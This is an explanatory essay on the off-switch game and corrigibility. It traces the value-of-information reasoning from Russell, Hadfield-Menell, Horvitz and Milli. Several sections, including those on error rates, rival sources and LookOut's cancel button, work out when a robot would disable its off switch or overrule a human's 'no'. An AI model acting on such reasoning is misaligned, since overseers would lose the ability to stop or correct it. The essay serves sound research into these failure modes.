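The fourth edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), opens with the stronger claim that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective."

Some readers objected to the "only if". A designer can give a machine a reason to accept shutdown without any uncertainty, by rewarding it for being off or penalizing it heavily for staying on. A machine might also let its owner press the switch because it is certain that she enjoys pressing it. Other designs penalize a machine for changing how well it could pursue other goals, which can give it an incentive to shut down even if it has no model of the human.

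All of this is right about machines in general, but none of it is a counterexample to the theorem. The chapter that Russell and Norvig were previewing analyses a machine that shares the human's payoff, places no special value on being on or off, and can gain from shutdown only through what the human knows. Such a machine has an incentive to defer only if it is missing some information. The sentence in the opening chapter leaves out these restrictions, so a reader who stops there will be misled.

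The "if" is also too strong. A machine can be very uncertain about the objective and still know what to do, as when Robbie's range for the hotel runs from 0 to +100 and the answer is certain to be yes. The word "objective" is too narrow, since Robbie can know Harriet's tastes perfectly and still gain by asking her when she has news that it lacks.

So Robbie has to be unsure whether Harriet, knowing what she knows, would make the same choice. Russell says nearly this in the main text of *Human Compatible*, where he writes that Robbie will prefer to let Harriet switch it off unless it is certain that it is about to do what she would do herself. The proof in the endnote is a little narrower. It compares deferring only with acting, and those two tie only if Robbie is certain that Harriet likes the plan. But if Robbie is certain that she will hate the plan, it doesn't need her answer either, because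 it can drop the plan without asking. Russell also writes that information is "always useful" for improving Robbie's decisions, but the theorem shows only that information is never harmful on average.

### Preferences as facts about a person

Unlike the firm, which was unsure about a fact, Robbie is unsure about a preference. Russell emphasizes this difference. He writes that AI researchers made uncertainty a central concern in the 1980s but kept assuming that the machine knew its objective perfectly. He calls this a "huge blind spot".

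In an endnote, however, he concedes that the two kinds of uncertainty are formally equivalent. Being unsure what you like is mathematically the same as being sure that you like likable things but unsure which things are likable. For decision theory he refers readers to a 1979 chapter by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, and for game theory to John Harsanyi, who published three papers on the subject in 1967 and 1968.

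Harsanyi studied games in which the players do not know one another's payoffs. Each player has to guess what the others want, what they think she wants, what they think she thinks they want, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding an imaginary chance move at the start of the game. This move assigns each player a type, which determines what that player wants, and each player sees only her own type. Everybody knows the probabilities of the types and the payoffs that go with them. A player does not know which types the others were assigned, but that is an ordinary fact about an earlier move in the game.

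The off-switch game uses this device. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe U as the human's type, drawn from a prior, and model the robot's uncertainty about her preferences as uncertainty about which type was drawn.

The coffee robot's uncertainty can be described as uncertainty about its objective or about a fact. In the first description, the robot is unsure which of two utility functions is right, one that scores coffee 1 and tea 0 or one that reverses those scores. In the second, it is sure of its utility function, which scores the owner's favourite drink 1 and the other 0, but unsure which drink is the favourite. Both descriptions give the same score to each drink for each kind of owner, so every calculation comes out the same. The proof of the value-of-information theorem doesn't depend on what the states represent.

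Russell calls the device "just a trick" because it turns being liked by a person into a property of objects. The objection has some force when people are unsure about their own preferences. Someone who wonders whether she will like her first oyster is unsure about her own tastes as well as about oysters. The objection is much weaker for Robbie, because Harriet's preferences are facts about the world outside Robbie. Robbie's objective of satisfying those preferences is fixed, so Robbie, like the firm, is unsure only about what would achieve it.

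Treating preferences as facts still leaves the difficulty of putting several possible utility functions on a common scale. The robot that thought its owner was 70% likely to prefer coffee and 30% likely to prefer tea, and couldn't ask, brought coffee because the right drink scored 1 in either case. But an owner who prefers tea has the same preference between the drinks whether tea scores 1 or 3. If the designer happened to write 3, tea would have an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 against 0.7 for coffee, and the robot would bring tea. Watching the owner choose between the two drinks cannot settle which scale is right. The hotel example avoids the problem by assuming that every hypothesis about Harriet gives a value in the same units.

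Theorem 1 holds at any scale of U. Multiplying U by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so a human who never errs gives the same answers and Δ cannot become negative. The size of Δ does change, which matters when asking has a downside to weigh against Δ.

### When the average reward is enough

If unknown preferences are just another unknown fact, AI researchers had one good technical reason to ignore them, which is that an uncertain reward can be replaced by its average. This result is usually stated for the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that acts over time. At each step the machine is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

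Suppose the true reward function is one of R₁, R₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Let n(s, a) be the number of times, on average, that a given plan takes action *a* in state *s*. If nothing the machine observes depends on which reward function is the true one, these numbers are the same for all of them, and the plan's expected total reward is

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₛ,ₐ n(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ n(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)].

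The expression in brackets is the average reward. The plan that is best for the average reward is therefore best for the uncertain machine, so a programmer can put in the average at the start and ignore the rest.

The proof takes n(s, a) outside the sum over reward functions. This step is invalid if the machine sees evidence about the reward and acts on it, because its actions then depend on which reward function is the true one. The robot that asks its owner which drink to bring always scores 1. Averaging the rewards first gives the wrong score because it treats the owner's answer as unrelated to the drink the owner wants. In that calculation, the robot brings coffee 70% of the time for an average reward of 0.7 and tea 30% of the time for an average reward of 0.3. The total is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, which is worse than the 0.7 from always bringing coffee.

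Russell's slides put the rule and its exception on one page, with observable human actions as the example of further information about the objective. Similarly, the firm loses nothing by treating the launch as a sure 20 if it has no way to test its product, but it loses 30 if it could consult a clairvoyant, because it will see no reason to ask. A machine that averages loses the value of the information it then ignores.

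A machine can benefit from planning for information before it arrives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses games in which the human tells the machine the true reward only after the machine has been at work for a while. The best plan balances the average reward under the prior against the machine's ability to achieve whichever objective it may later receive. A cook who doesn't know what the day's first customers will order faces this problem, and should get ready for a range of orders. A cook who looked only at the average might make a large pot of the most popular dish and have no stove free for anything else. Waiting in the off-switch game is a simple case of such planning, since it keeps both acting and switching off possible until the human has spoken.

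### What a veto leaves out

Harriet's one-word answer was worth as much as perfect information because Robbie was considering only one action. If he were considering several, her answer could be worth less.

Suppose a robot can do A, do B, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. A is worth +10 or −10 and B is worth +8 or −12, independently and with even odds. Without information, A is worth 0 on average and B is worth −2, so the robot can do no better than 0. If it proposes A to a human who never errs, she permits it half the time, so proposing A is worth ½ × 10 = 5. Proposing B instead would be worth ½ × 8 = 4. A robot with perfect information would do A whenever A is good, which is worth 5. It would also do B in the quarter of cases where A is bad and B is good, which adds ¼ × 8 = 2. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 7, which is 2 more than the value of the human's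 veto.

The missing 2 comes from cases where the human stops A and would welcome B but has no way to say so. The classical theory already covers this, because the veto, like the market test, is an observation that gives less than perfect information. So Δ is generally the value of one particular observation, and it equals the EVPI only when that observation is enough to identify the best action.

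The robot can recover the loss and get the full 7 if it may ask a second question, proposing B after the human refuses A. But if it proposes B first and the human permits anything better than nothing, she will accept B at 8 in cases where A would have given her 10, and the two questions together are worth only 6.5.

Further questions also make it less clear what a refusal means. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds in which action *a* is worth −1 and action *b* is worth +1. The robot proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes from her order that *a* is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which it might find something better, so instead of shutting off, it does nothing for that round and proposes *b* in the next.

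Their remedy is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. She can say "wait" if another action is worth trying and "shut off" if none is. The robot can then infer from an order to shut off that it has nothing to gain by staying on, so it complies. The improvement comes entirely from the added answer, with no change to the robot's objective.

### The cost of asking

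These examples have assumed that asking a question takes nothing from the human's payoff. If it does, the loss is subtracted from Δ, just as the price of a market test is subtracted from the value of the test. For the robot with a normal belief and a mean of 10, a question that loses the human 1 point is worth asking only if the standard deviation is above about 10.7.

The two theorems therefore still correspond when asking has drawbacks, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to defer. Freedman and Gleave point out that these drawbacks add up quickly when a machine has many decisions to make. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. Such a robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. If each question gains the owner half a point on average but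 takes away one, a hundred questions leave the owner 50 points worse off.

The robot could ask about a whole day's work at once, but people judge long, complicated plans badly, and an answer is worth less the more often it is wrong. Asking about smaller steps gets more reliable answers but interrupts people more often. Freedman and Gleave expect the best robot to compromise between the two, which means it will sometimes act on an uncertain guess without giving anyone the chance to stop it. They are not sure whether to call such a robot corrigible, since it still shuts off when told to. This hardly matters for mugs and plates, but it matters a great deal for an action that nobody can undo, where the robot's decision to ask depends on its own estimate of how bad the action might be.

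The robot also has to know how much a question would inconvenience Harriet. When Russell adds this inconvenience to the hotel example, he assumes Robbie knows at least that Harriet's time is valuable. The firm can read the price of a market test off an invoice, but Robbie has to estimate the inconvenience from the same incomplete knowledge of Harriet that made the question worth asking. If it overestimates her dislike of interruptions, it will ask too seldom. A robot that is certain about U doesn't need this estimate, because any inconvenience at all is enough to stop it asking, even if the human never errs.

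## Who had applied this reasoning to unknown preferences before 2016?

Economists and computer scientists had applied the value of information to unknown preferences for about forty years before the off-switch game. By 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had published nearly the same calculation that Russell later illustrated with Robbie and the hotel, including a penalty for interrupting the user. None of them asked whether the machine would leave a person able to stop it.

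In an endnote to *Human Compatible*, Russell names one "obvious exception" to the blind spot he sees in AI, researchers who work on preference elicitation, or finding out what a user wants. His examples are a 2003 paper by Craig Boutilier and a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and colleagues. There are earlier exceptions, and the oldest come from economics.

### Unsure of one's own tastes

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley to build a reservoir. Suppose the reservoir is worth 10, and leaving the valley alone is worth either 0 or 18 to the public, with even odds. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the reservoir. But if the planner will learn the valley's value in a year, and a reservoir built then is still worth 8, waiting is worth ½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13, which is more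 than the 10 from building now. The planner who compares averages makes the same mistake as the robot that averages coffee and tea.

David Kreps, an economist, turned this into a theory of menus in 1979. A diner who must book a restaurant today, and doesn't know what she will feel like eating tonight, has reason to prefer the place that serves both steak and chicken. Kreps proved that anyone who never prefers a smaller menu, and who meets one further condition, chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and expected to pick the best dish under whichever one turned up. The value of a menu is then

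E[max U(x)],

where the maximum runs over the dishes *x* on the menu and the average runs over the possible tastes.

If the menu contains "act", worth U, and "switch off", worth 0, Kreps's formula gives E[max(U, 0)], which is the value of waiting in the off-switch game when the human never errs. Acting at once reduces the menu to "act", and switching off reduces it to "switch off". So one half of the off-switch theorem, that waiting is never worse, amounts to saying that a menu of two items is at least as good as either item alone. In Kreps's theory, though, the same person chooses the menu and then an item from it, while in the off-switch game the robot chooses the menu and the human chooses the item.

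In the models of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Kreps, information arrives with time, but in Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot's theory of adaptive utility, the decision-maker seeks it out. Cyert and DeGroot presented the theory at a symposium in 1974, and the 1979 chapter that Russell cites is a reprint. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) observe that decision theorists usually let people revise their probabilities in the light of new information, but not their utilities. Their own decision-maker has a prior over her utility function and updates that prior by Bayes' rule when an experience turns out better or worse than she expected.

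Suppose someone has never eaten an oyster. Her usual starter is worth 5 to her, and oysters are worth either 9 or 0, with even odds. For a single dinner she should have the usual, because 5 is more than the oysters' expected 4.5. For two dinners she should try the oysters first. She expects 4.5 on the first night. On the second she has oysters again if she liked them and the usual if she didn't, for an expected ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7. The total is 11.5, against 10 for having the usual twice. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this sort of exploration as an investment that yields information.

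The diner example applied the value of information to an unknown preference decades before the off-switch game. The diner learns what she likes by tasting the food herself, so there is no second party for her to defer to.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* adds a second party, the user of a program called LookOut. LookOut worked on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked her whether she wanted one, or left her alone.

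The probability came from a text classifier, which Horvitz trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. The program kept learning from use. If the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another example that called for the calendar. LookOut was uncertain what its user wanted and learned about it from her behaviour, so it already had counterparts to two of Russell's three principles.

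Horvitz begins with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Write *p* for the probability that the user wants the service. There are four possible outcomes, and the program needs a utility for each. Asking adds two more. Horvitz puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the numbers open, so suppose they are these:

| | She wants to schedule | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
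| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Call the benefit of acting when she wants it B, which here is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Call the harm of acting when she doesn't H, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, that is, when

p > H / (B + H).

With these numbers the threshold is 50%. Horvitz plots the expected utility of acting and of doing nothing against *p* as two straight lines, and the threshold is the point where they cross.

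Asking the user adds a third line to the graph. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action and usually worse than doing what the user wants, so its line is flatter than the line for acting and can lie above both other lines in the middle of the graph. There are then two thresholds instead of one. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

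Horvitz treats the two utilities of asking as given. They are easier to interpret if the user always answers correctly and the program always does what she says. Asking then leads to the right outcome in both columns, minus some annoyance *c*, which in the table is 0.1. Asking beats doing nothing when p × B is greater than *c*, and it beats acting when (1 − p) × H is greater than *c*. So the program asks when

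c / B < p < 1 − c / H,

which here means between 17% and 83%. At 50%, asking is worth 0.8, and acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.6. If the annoyance rises to 0.3, the two thresholds meet at 50% and the program never gains by asking.

These options correspond closely to the robot's:

| LookOut | Robot in the off-switch game |
|---|---|
| Opens the calendar unasked | Acts |
| Asks, then does as the user says | Waits |
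| Does nothing | Switches itself off |

The arithmetic also matches the off-switch game. Compared with doing nothing, opening the calendar is worth +0.6 with probability *p* and −0.6 otherwise, so U has two possible values. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of the expected losses that waiting avoids, here (1 − p) × H, and the expected benefits it keeps, here p × B. Horvitz's program asks when both amounts are greater than *c*, which means Δ is greater than *c*. If asking is free, the two thresholds move out to 0 and 1, so the program asks unless it is certain. This is the first theorem of the off-switch game for an action with one good and one bad possible value.

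Horvitz's graph covers only a single goal that the user either has or doesn't have, and he did not state the result as a theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove it for any belief about U and then study how human error affects it. Horvitz's two utilities for asking could account for the average effect of wrong answers, but they would not show what causes that effect.

Horvitz is more thorough, however, about the burden a question places on the user. His thresholds depend on the user's situation. If she is deep in another task, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so the program needs a higher probability that she wants it before it acts. If she has a large screen, the threshold falls because the calendar is less likely to cover what she is looking at. It also falls if she is in a hurry, because doing nothing then leaves her worse off. Horvitz timed several users and found that they wanted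 more time before an offer of help when the message was longer, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

The user could also enter her own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. This partly solves Robbie's problem of having to guess how much Harriet disliked interruptions, but LookOut still used default utilities for anyone who left the settings alone.

In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted its help. If she said "not now" or "go away", it nodded and disappeared. If she said nothing, it waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and left. In the patent application filed in April 1999, Horvitz distinguishes an automatic action from a suggested one, which the program performs only after the user actually approves it. The suggested action is very close to the robot's option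 of waiting.

The sixth of Horvitz's twelve design principles recommends giving users an efficient way to start or terminate the service themselves, because a program that acts under uncertainty will sometimes choose badly. But this is advice to designers. The program does not control whether the user can dismiss it, and Horvitz had no reason to consider what it would do if it did.

Designers of interactive systems still learn this framework. In a 2026 university lecture on when a system should act unprompted, Mutlu presents the 1999 paper as the foundational one.

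### Choosing which question to ask

LookOut asked the user one question, which could be answered with a word. A doctor who wants to know how a patient feels about dozens of possible outcomes has a harder task, because patients tire and find such questions difficult. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used the value of information to decide which questions were worth asking.

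Chajewska and colleagues use the example of prenatal testing. Two tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35. The researchers found that the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes, so a rule based on age alone would suit some women badly.

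Their program starts with a prior over the patient's utility function, estimated from other women's answers. It then asks her standard questions, such as whether she would prefer a particular outcome for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, a woman who prefers the certain outcome gives it a utility above 0.7. The program updates its probabilities, recalculates the best strategy and picks the next question.

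The program picks the question with the highest value of information. To find it, Chajewska and colleagues treat the expected utility of the best strategy as a function of the woman's utility for one outcome. This gives Ramsey's diagram with a preference instead of a probability on the horizontal axis. They also prove that the most valuable place to split the range of possible utilities is always a point where two strategies have equal expected utility. If the advice changes only once, from testing to not testing at a utility of 0.6, the program should ask whether her utility is above or below 0.6.

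The program stops asking the patient questions when her expected loss from following its current advice, instead of the strategy that is best for her, falls below a fixed limit. This expected loss is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about her preferences, so it is the counterpart of Δ for a human who never errs. Chajewska and colleagues were computing it for real people's preferences in 2000.

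They tested the method on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, building the prior from four-fifths of the women and trying it on the rest. The model had 108 possible outcomes. The results varied with the mother's age, which changes the medical risks:

| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
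| Average loss of utility, on the 0 to 1 scale | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were usually enough, although under the looser limit the advice was sometimes badly wrong for the person receiving it. The program tended to overestimate the remaining loss, so it erred towards asking more questions. The prior was crude because it was based on only 51 women, and Chajewska and colleagues had to assume that the women's preferences did not vary with age.

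*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) addresses a weakness of choosing one question at a time. Suppose Robbie might book Harriet a weekend package with a boat trip and a seafood dinner. The package is worth +10 if she likes both and −12 otherwise, and she likes each with a probability of ½, independently. If Robbie asks only about boats and hears "yes", the package is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −1, so Robbie still doesn't book. The same is true if Robbie asks only about seafood. Neither question is worth anything alone, so a program that looks one question ahead will ask neither. But together they are worth ¼ × 10 = 2.5. If each question takes away 1 point, and Robbie asks the second only after a "yes" to the first, the questions take away 1.5 on average, which leaves a gain of 1.

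Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole conversation as a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a model of a machine that acts over time without seeing the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. The machine can ask a question, which carries a penalty and changes only its beliefs, or make a decision, which ends the process. Users may answer wrongly, with fixed probabilities of a false "yes" and a false "no". Wängberg and colleagues later described the human in the off-switch game in much the same way.

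Most of the paper deals with computation, because the possible utility functions form a continuous space and the standard methods for solving a POMDP don't apply. For the history of deference, the important feature is that the machine makes the final decision. It treats the user's answers as evidence, and may act against them if it calculates that they are unreliable enough. LookOut, by contrast, followed the user's answer once it had asked.

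All of this reasoning averages over several possible utility functions, which raises the problem of scale from the coffee and tea example. Boutilier addressed this problem in 2003, in the paper on "expected expected utility" that Russell cites. One solution is to assume that every possible utility function has the same best and worst outcomes, and to set their utilities to 1 and 0. For the coffee robot, the best outcome could be getting both drinks and the worst getting neither. This assumption is strong, since people may disagree about which outcome is worst. Boutilier also noted that games with incomplete information, which Harsanyi studied, use the same kind of distribution over utility functions.

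This work has continued alongside Russell's programme. Boutilier's *Research Papers available online* lists a 2024 conference paper on preference elicitation that he wrote with Tuomas Sandholm and others.

### Helping with a hidden goal

Fern and colleagues, Russell's other exception, built assistants that mostly watch the person they help. They published the model in 2007 and a longer treatment in 2014. The assistant cannot see the person's goal, so it infers it from what she does and takes actions that should reduce her remaining effort. In one of their test games, the player walks through a grid of rooms to collect things such as food or wood, and the assistant helps by opening doors. If she has been heading for the wood, it opens the doors that lead there.

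Like Boutilier's model, this is a POMDP with the person's aims as the hidden state. It is closer to Russell's picture of a household robot, because the person and the machine act in the same world and the machine infers her aims from her ordinary behaviour. But opening the wrong door does little damage, and the assistant cannot stop her from going another way.

### An option the earlier machines did not have

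| Work | Preferences in doubt | Source of information | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher; Henry | The public's | Time | The planner |
| Kreps | The chooser's own | Time | The chooser |
| Cyert and DeGroot | The consumer's own | Trying things | The consumer |
| Horvitz | The user's | Her behaviour and her answer | The program if it is confident, otherwise the user |
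| Chajewska and colleagues | The patient's | Her answers | The patient, with advice |
| Boutilier | The user's | Her answers, some of them wrong | The machine |
| Fern and colleagues | The user's | Her actions | Both, as they go along |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The human's | Her decision to permit or stop | Whichever of the two the robot prefers |

The last row differs from the others because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the machine choose whether to disable its off switch. The earlier machines could act without consulting anyone by skipping a question, but their designers had already decided how much control the user kept. That was sensible, since they were trying to build helpful software.

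Horvitz's equations can answer the new question once someone asks it. Suppose LookOut is 90% sure that the user wants an appointment, so it fills one in without asking. She can cancel it with a click that takes negligible effort, but LookOut could remove the cancel button. With the utilities from the table, removing the button has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Keeping it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if she cancels only the appointments she doesn't want, so LookOut should keep the button. But if she also cancels more than one in nine of the appointments she does want, removing the button has the higher expected utility.

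## Does wanting the human's information mean accepting the human's decision?

No, a machine can want to know what a person would decide and still prefer to make the final choice itself. LookOut, for example, could have asked the user whether she wanted an appointment and then filled one in regardless of her answer. The value-of-information theorem supports only learning the human's decision while staying free to act against it. It does not support deferring, which also lets the human make the choice.

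If the robot is sure to process the answer correctly, listening is worth at least as much as deferring, because a listener can always obey. In the off-switch game, deferring is worth

P(yes) × E[U | yes],

and listening is worth

P(yes) × max(E[U | yes], 0) + P(no) × max(E[U | no], 0).

Wanting the human's information amounts to accepting the human's decision only if the action still looks good to the robot after a "yes" and bad after a "no", so that the robot would choose to follow either answer. This condition always holds when the human never errs.

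### An error rate of 1.2%

Neth shows how few mistakes it takes to separate the two. Take again the hotel worth between −10 and +90, which Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet will like. It is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't. Now suppose that Robbie gets the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

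Booking at once is worth 40, so deferring is better only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

| Error rate | Deferring | Listening | Value of the hotel after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | −5 |
| 1% | 40.1 | 40.1 | −0.8 |
| 2% | 39.7 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 38.5 | 40 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 40 | 20 |

At an error rate of 2%, Robbie would book the hotel whatever Harriet said. Her answer is then worth nothing to Robbie, like the market test that was right 60% of the time. Hearing it does no harm, but Robbie expects a worse outcome if her answer decides the booking.

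Robbie can overrule Harriet's "no" even when it thinks she is probably right. At this error rate, it still assigns an 84% probability to her disliking the hotel after she refuses it. It books anyway because a wrongly refused hotel would have been worth 45 to her on average, while an unwanted one would take away only 5.

A simpler rule from machine learning would have Robbie defer here. *Learning to defer* methods send each case either to a model or to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that if all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to hand a case over when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Harriet is right 98% of the time and a Robbie that always books is right 90% of the time, so under this rule Robbie would defer to Harriet. Robbie's own calculation favors not deferring because it weighs mistakes by their size.

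Neth suggests several reasons why a robot might doubt the answer it receives. A bad microphone could turn "yes" into "no", though an engineer can probably fix that. But people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and give misleading answers for strategic reasons. Designers could try to make the robot ignore these possibilities, but Neth expects such a robot to understand people badly and fail at tasks like the negotiation game Diplomacy. Getting the error rate very low doesn't help much either, because a more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate. If Robbie's range for the hotel is −1 to +99, an error rate of about one in ten thousand is enough to stop it deferring.

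### When a veto would change the robot's mind

The last column of the table explains the threshold. Take any robot that would act if left to itself. Its estimate of U is an average over the two answers it might hear:

E[U] = P(yes) × E[U | yes] + P(no) × E[U | no].

Acting collects both terms and deferring collects only the first. Deferring therefore gains

−P(no) × E[U | no],

which is positive exactly when E[U | no] is negative. In other words, deferring beats acting exactly when a veto would change the robot's mind. Similarly, a robot that would otherwise switch itself off gains from deferring exactly when a "yes" would persuade it to act.

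This holds for any belief about U and any pattern of human error (Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper works out the same difference for a bell curve). It also relates the incentive to defer, Δ, to the value of information, which is what the machine gains by listening to the human instead of deciding at once. As long as a "yes" is better news about the action than a "no", the value of information equals Δ when Δ is positive and zero when Δ is negative.

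So the robot in this game never willingly accepts a veto that it expects to disagree with. It leaves the off switch working because it expects to agree with any decision to press it. This is weaker deference than most people would want from a machine with an off switch, since the switch is there to stop a machine that is wrong and doesn't know it.

The difference between wanting Harriet's information and accepting her decision matters with a physical switch, because the switch cuts the power whether or not the robot is persuaded. A robot that values her opinion but not her veto can disable the switch and keep asking what she thinks.

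### Another source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state a related limitation at the end of their paper. In their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source of information, they write, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

Robbie could do better by using Harriet's information than by accepting her decision. In Russell's original example, the hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet. If her answers are right 90% of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4. Suppose Robbie could instead read her old hotel reviews and predict from them, correctly 95% of the time, whether she will like this one. Disabling the switch, reading the reviews and then deciding is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7.

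Robbie could read the reviews and still leave the switch alone, but it would have no reason to leave it alone. If the reviews are favourable and Harriet's errors are independent of the errors in the reviews, her "no" would no longer change Robbie's judgement, so her power to enforce it could only stop Robbie from doing what it still thinks is best.

This problem doesn't arise if Harriet never errs and asking her is free, because no other source can then improve on her answer. But when people make mistakes, the incentive to defer depends on how their judgement compares with everything else the machine can consult. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the lack of a rival source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. This condition is hard for a capable machine to meet, because it will usually have many other sources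 to consult.

### Obedience over many orders

A robot's own memory is one such source. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders from the same person. Each order names one of several actions, and the robot may take a different one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the price and location of a hotel. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders.

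Milli and colleagues study a robot that always hears a person's orders and only has to decide whether to obey them. They compare a robot that obeys blindly with one that works out what the person wants and does that. They prove that the best version of the second robot never does worse on average than the first, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Its advantage comes from using the orders as information over many rounds instead of always following them.

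Suppose Robbie assumes that Harriet always prefers the same drink but asks for the wrong one 10% of the time. If she has asked for coffee nine times and today asks for tea, Robbie puts the odds that she prefers coffee at about 43 million to one and brings her coffee. If today's order was a slip, she is better off. But if she just felt like tea, Robbie is almost certain and wrong, because its model doesn't allow her taste to vary from day to day.

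Milli and colleagues looked for both effects in simulations. In each run they drew random weights for ten features, and in each round they offered ten actions with random features. The simulated person was noisily rational, with β set to 2. The robot used the weights that made her past orders most likely, a method called maximum likelihood.

A robot with the right model earned more than an obedient robot, and its lead grew towards the maximum possible. It obeyed less over time, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When the person made more mistakes, the robot's eventual lead was larger because there was more to correct, but the lead took longer to build because her orders were less reliable evidence of what she wanted.

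Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right list, and it still reached the largest possible lead over a robot that simply obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than the one that simply obeyed.

Missing features are dangerous. Suppose Robbie compares three hotels only by price and location. One is best on both, one is worst on both, and one is exactly in between. No weighting of price and location makes the middle hotel the single best. If Harriet orders it because it is quiet, Robbie can only interpret her order as a mistake.

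That suggests a test, which Milli and colleagues added to the robot. They prove that a maximum-likelihood robot will follow a person's first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best choice, provided the weights are bounded. If the robot treats each order as if it were the first and often finds that it would not have followed it, its list of features is probably incomplete. In the simulation, the robot obeyed the first ten orders while running this check, and kept obeying if the check indicated that features were missing. It did better than the plain robot when features were missing and equally well when none were.

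The maximum-likelihood robot also tolerates a wrong estimate of β, which describes how error-prone the person is. A wrong β scales all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. It can mislead the theoretically best robot, which combines the orders with a prior and uses β to determine how much the orders count. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. However, the simulated person made mistakes in just the way the robot assumed, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't.

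### Giving someone power of attorney

Philosophers have asked when it makes sense to defer to someone on every decision instead of just one. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues propose in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather have it made with the expert's opinions than with your own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

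They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold *t*,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must become high too, and likewise for low estimates. The off-switch game needs this to hold only for the quantity U and the threshold zero. If Harriet permits an action whenever her own estimate of U is zero or more, a robot that totally trusts her will think the action good after a "yes" and bad after a "no".

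Harriet can earn such trust even if she is unsure about the hotel and sometimes wrong, as long as Robbie's estimate of its value ends up with the same sign as hers. In Neth's example it doesn't, because at an error rate of 2%, Robbie still values the hotel at +2.8 after Harriet says "no".

Dorst and colleagues also describe an "anti-expert", who is always 80% confident of whichever of two possibilities is false. Suppose you think the two equally likely and can bet 1 at even odds on either. Deciding for yourself is worth 0 on average, and letting the anti-expert decide loses 1 every time, which is the worst possible result. But if you hear the anti-expert's opinion and bet the other way, you win 1 every time, as you would with perfect information.

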